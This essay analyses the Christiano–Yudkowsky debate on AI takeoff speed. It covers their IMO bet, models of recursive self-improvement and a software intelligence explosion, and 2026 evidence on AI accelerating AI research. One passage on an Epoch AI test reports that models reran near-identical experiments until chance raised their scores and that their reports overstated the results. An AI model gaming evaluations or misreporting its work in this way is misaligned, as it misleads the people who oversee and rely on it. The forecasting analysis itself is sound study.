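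The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, went the other way. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano clarified on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the AI had to exist before the contest.

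In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. The prediction market on the question resolved yes, and according to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed the result.

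Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, so he won one bit of credit. By simple betting rules, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice the weight of Christiano. If no AI had won, Christiano's relative weight would have grown by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. But he warned against applying the rule mechanically, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

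Christiano had also said that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yet he didn't think the bet was strong evidence on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving. The result supports this caution. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* called the gold medal an incremental step, mostly in reliability, and pointed out that AI had failed on the one very hard problem. Christiano had clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but the improvement does not seem to have come in one jump.

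OpenAI's IMO work fits both Yudkowsky's view and Christiano's. The company's researchers told Sequoia Capital, in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that the core team had only three people. Yudkowsky would expect a small group to be able to pull ahead. But the three built on the work of many colleagues at OpenAI, which is very well funded, as Christiano would expect.

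Christiano's forecast that coding assistants would gain value smoothly has held up fairly well. In 2021 these tools suggested a few lines of code, and many useful products came between them and the agents that wrote Anthropic's Fermat proof. This is only weak evidence for his view over Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky also thought in 2021 that a better version of Codex, the OpenAI model behind an early assistant, could be useful in many parts of the economy.

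Christiano was wrong to expect Nvidia's markup on its chips to erode. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, rose from about 65% to about 75% between its 2022 and 2025 financial years. This is some evidence against his assumption that competitors quickly enter markets with large profits, but expensive chips are compatible with both sudden and gradual takeoff.

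Years of smooth progress are only weak evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky also expects most years to look smooth. In 2021, Yudkowsky predicted that Christiano would win small points in most weeks, and that he himself would win back more once every year or two.

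## When copies do AI research, does progress speed up gradually or suddenly?

Unlike copies of an audio player, copies of an AI system can help build the next version. The earlier example of *N* copies working beside *H* researchers assumed that each copy's ability *q* doubled every year, whatever the copies were doing. If they do AI research, *q* rises faster when there are more of them or when each is more able, and that rise makes them even more useful. This feedback loop is the hardest case for gradualists because it could quickly turn a small advance into a huge one.

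In 2018 Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He gave numbers for this claim in the September 2021 exchanges.

### Time to foom

An AI's *time to foom* is how long it would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. Christiano expected this time to fall along a fairly smooth curve, and guessed that it would halve about once a year. An AI that needs two years to foom would therefore come before one that needs two hours. Yudkowsky agreed, but doubted that the slower AI would come more than two years before the faster one.

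Two years is about 17,500 hours, so cutting the time an AI needs to reach superintelligence from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings. At Christiano's rate of one halving a year, that would take 13 years, but developers wouldn't have to wait that long for superintelligence. If they set the two-year AI to work at once, they would have superintelligence in two years. If they waited a year for the one-year AI, they would finish at the same time, and if they waited two years for the six-month AI, they would finish six months later. The first foom would therefore take a year or two and end about 11 years before anyone could build the two-hour version.

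This works only if the time to foom is already finite, though long, while AI is still weak. Yudkowsky didn't think that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would foom even if it had a billion times as long to think, and Christiano agreed. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the exchange, suggested that they really differed over how long the time to foom would be when it first became finite. Yudkowsky expected it to be short, while Christiano expected it to be long and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

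### The crossover point

Christiano asked why an AI civilization working entirely on its own would suddenly go from almost no progress to very rapid progress. If AI gets steadily better at AI research, there should be a *crossover point*, when AI-driven progress becomes as fast as human-driven progress. AI would take over the research then, before it could double its abilities in ten seconds. Christiano thought culture had overtaken biological evolution in the same way, when the two were about equally fast.

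Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to find such a point. He expected little sign of the speed-up beforehand, based on the precedent of human evolution.

One reader of the exchange suggested a simple equation that has some of what both men wanted. If *A* is the ability of AI, its rate of improvement is

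d*A*/d*t* = *h* + *fA*

where *h* is what people contribute and *fA* is what AI contributes. While *A* is small, progress follows a nearly straight line. When *A* is large, it is exponential. The crossover comes at *A* = *h*/*f*, where progress is twice as fast as people alone could make it. The change from one kind of growth to the other is real, but there is no moment at which the speed jumps.

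Christiano replied that this was the right sort of model, although he expected growth to go from exponential to hyperbolic. With people doing the research, he thought AI would double in efficiency about once a year. Once AI did most of it, he expected doublings of six months, then three months, and so on:

| Doubling after AI takes over | Time it takes | Time since takeover | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
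| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| 2nd | 3 months | 9 months | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6½ weeks | 10½ months | 8 times |
| 5th | 11 days | 11.6 months | 32 times |
| 10th | 9 hours | 1 year less 9 hours | 1,024 times |

The infinite series adds up to one year, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point, but long before then it would be far too fast for people to follow, even though it is perfectly regular.

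### The chain-reaction objection

Yudkowsky thought Christiano was wrong about how feedback works. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to some number of neutrons in the next generation, called the multiplication factor. If the factor is 0.999, a single neutron yields 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + …, or about 1,000 neutrons in all, and the reaction dies out. If the factor is 1.001, the reaction grows without limit, even though the two materials could be almost identical. He wrote that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might therefore come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it.

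The arithmetic is right, but the difference takes many generations to show. After 100 generations, the totals are about 95 and 105 neutrons. After 10,000, they are about 1,000 and 22 million. In an exploding bomb, a generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the delay hardly matters. If a generation of AI research took a month, activity would take about 58 years to double at a factor of 1.001. To double in seven months, it would need a factor of about 1.1.

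So the chain reaction gives a sudden takeoff only if the factor moves quickly from just below 1 to well above it, or if each generation is very short. By predicting a smooth curve, Christiano in effect claims that the factor rises slowly. Yudkowsky expected a missing piece of the design to raise it suddenly. He could also point out that some improvements don't need a new training run lasting months. An AI that rewrites the programs around itself, for example, might finish a generation in an afternoon.

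### People working with AI

Christiano thought human researchers and AI together would probably be faster than AI alone, because each is good at things the other does badly. Research would therefore speed up before AI could do it alone. He was willing to drop this assumption for the sake of argument. The most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible was one in which AI replaced human researchers and earlier systems had no physical effect on the economy.

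Cooperation between people and AI can also hide a coming jump in speed. Suppose people do 10% of the steps in a research project and AI does the rest instantly. The project goes ten times as fast as before. If the human share falls to 1%, it goes 100 times as fast, and if the last human step disappears, nothing in this calculation limits the speed. A slight improvement that lets AI do that step could therefore speed up research enormously.

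Christiano argued in 2018 that people would not be such a sharp bottleneck by the time they were removed from AI research. He reasoned that developers would rather accept a slightly worse decision from an AI than have thousands of copies wait a week for a person to make a better one, so they would remove people who were still improving the results a little. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly described how cars replaced horses or how Go programs replaced people.

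I find Christiano's argument convincing for routine decisions, but less so for safety checks, which developers may keep despite the delay and then abandon under pressure. Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

### A software intelligence explosion

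New chips and factories take time, so the quickest feedback loop would run through software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether fully automating AI research would make AI progress accelerate with a fixed amount of hardware, a scenario called a *software intelligence explosion*. It argues that soon after full automation, developers could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would speed up at once. Whether it would then keep speeding up depends on how much better software improves the AI researchers and how much harder further improvements become to find, since the easiest ones come first.

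To compare these forces, let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. For example, if software quality has been doubling every six months and research effort every year, *r* is 2. Now suppose AI does all the research, so doubling software quality also doubles research effort. In a simple version of the model, where twice the effort gives twice the speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

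| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns | 50% | 1 year |
| 2 | 71% | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3 years |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 12 years |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. The top row has the same doubling times as Christiano's series, so it shows the high returns to research that his series would require if hardware didn't also grow. Forethought concluded from past data that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1.

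The threshold in this model is in the research itself rather than in the AI. Making an AI slightly smarter does not move *r* from 0.8 to 2. According to the report, the explosion it describes doesn't depend on any discontinuous jump in what AI can do. The argument that progress speeds up immediately after full automation is the copying argument again, and gradualists would answer it the same way.

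Computing power is the main limit on the speed of progress. A million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once. Training each new system could also take months. Forethought thinks both obstacles would slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent it, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

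In 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that doubling hardware would make AI arrive about three months sooner, while Christiano guessed around a year. Forethought estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, so doubling hardware would equal roughly six months of software progress, which falls between the two guesses.

### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

For five years after the 2021 exchanges, there was little direct evidence about the crossover point. Then METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined the company's data on model performance, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying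 that it could help competitors.

METR's published estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

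Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI also found that progress on several measures of AI ability had already sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, so the comparison period was not an especially slow one.

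Taken at face value, the 1.9 gives a rough estimate of how close Anthropic is to the crossover point. Progress has increased by 0.9 times its old rate, and 80% of that increase would mean AI is adding about 0.7 times as much progress as the company used to make in total. The ends of the confidence interval give 0.4 and 1.4. But some of the old progress came from larger training runs rather than researchers' ideas, so AI may already contribute more to software research than people used to. The calculation also assumes that the contributions of people and AI simply add up, which Christiano doubted.

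Cotra (2026) reasoned in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if better software accounts for the whole speed-up, software progress must have become perhaps two to three times as fast. In her simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. She settled on about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

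Kwa (2026) had earlier estimated the gain from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day, which was eight times as much as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

In Cotra's model, the speed of software progress scales with the square root of the effective number of researchers, which favors the gradualist view. If that number rose a hundredfold overnight, software progress would become only ten times as fast. That would still be a dramatic break, but a much smaller one than you would expect from the number of copies.

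Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research its model Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from general instructions while a person supervised, and Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

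The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks sudden partly because the measure counts only work that passes a fixed threshold. In August, Claude was at least collaborating in more than 90% of the work, so a modest improvement could move many tasks from collaboration to leadership at once. The measure also relies on Claude to rate Claude's contribution, which is an obvious weakness. If the 26% took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from work that people and Claude do together, as Christiano expected.

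AI working alone was much less impressive in a test by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical runs until chance produced better scores, and their reports overstated the results.

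Newer models that probably knew the published method did better, but they didn't fully solve the task either. This was a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast. Still, the result suggests that in 2026 the time to foom for a publicly available model working alone is either very long or infinite, even though the same kind of model already makes a company of human researchers much faster. Yudkowsky could reply that this is what we should expect to see shortly before AI gains whatever it still lacks.

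In late 2021, Christiano predicted that within five years AI would have "crappy versions" of several abilities, including proving theorems and running AI experiments it had proposed itself, but would not reach human level in any of them. He was badly wrong about proving theorems, but his description fits Epoch AI's result on AI research done without people quite well.

The METR result counts somewhat against the most abrupt version of Yudkowsky's view. AI has substantially helped Anthropic's research for months, and it has not gone from mediocre to overwhelming in an hour or a month. There may not have been a clear date when this help became important. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but could not be sure.

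A harder test is whether research speeds up on the schedule in Christiano's series. If October 2026 was roughly the crossover point, with research going twice as fast as before, it should be going four times as fast by April 2027 and eight times by July. Cotra similarly calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The speed-up will level off instead if the easy improvements run out or experiments need more computing power than Anthropic can get. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year, as Lorica notes.
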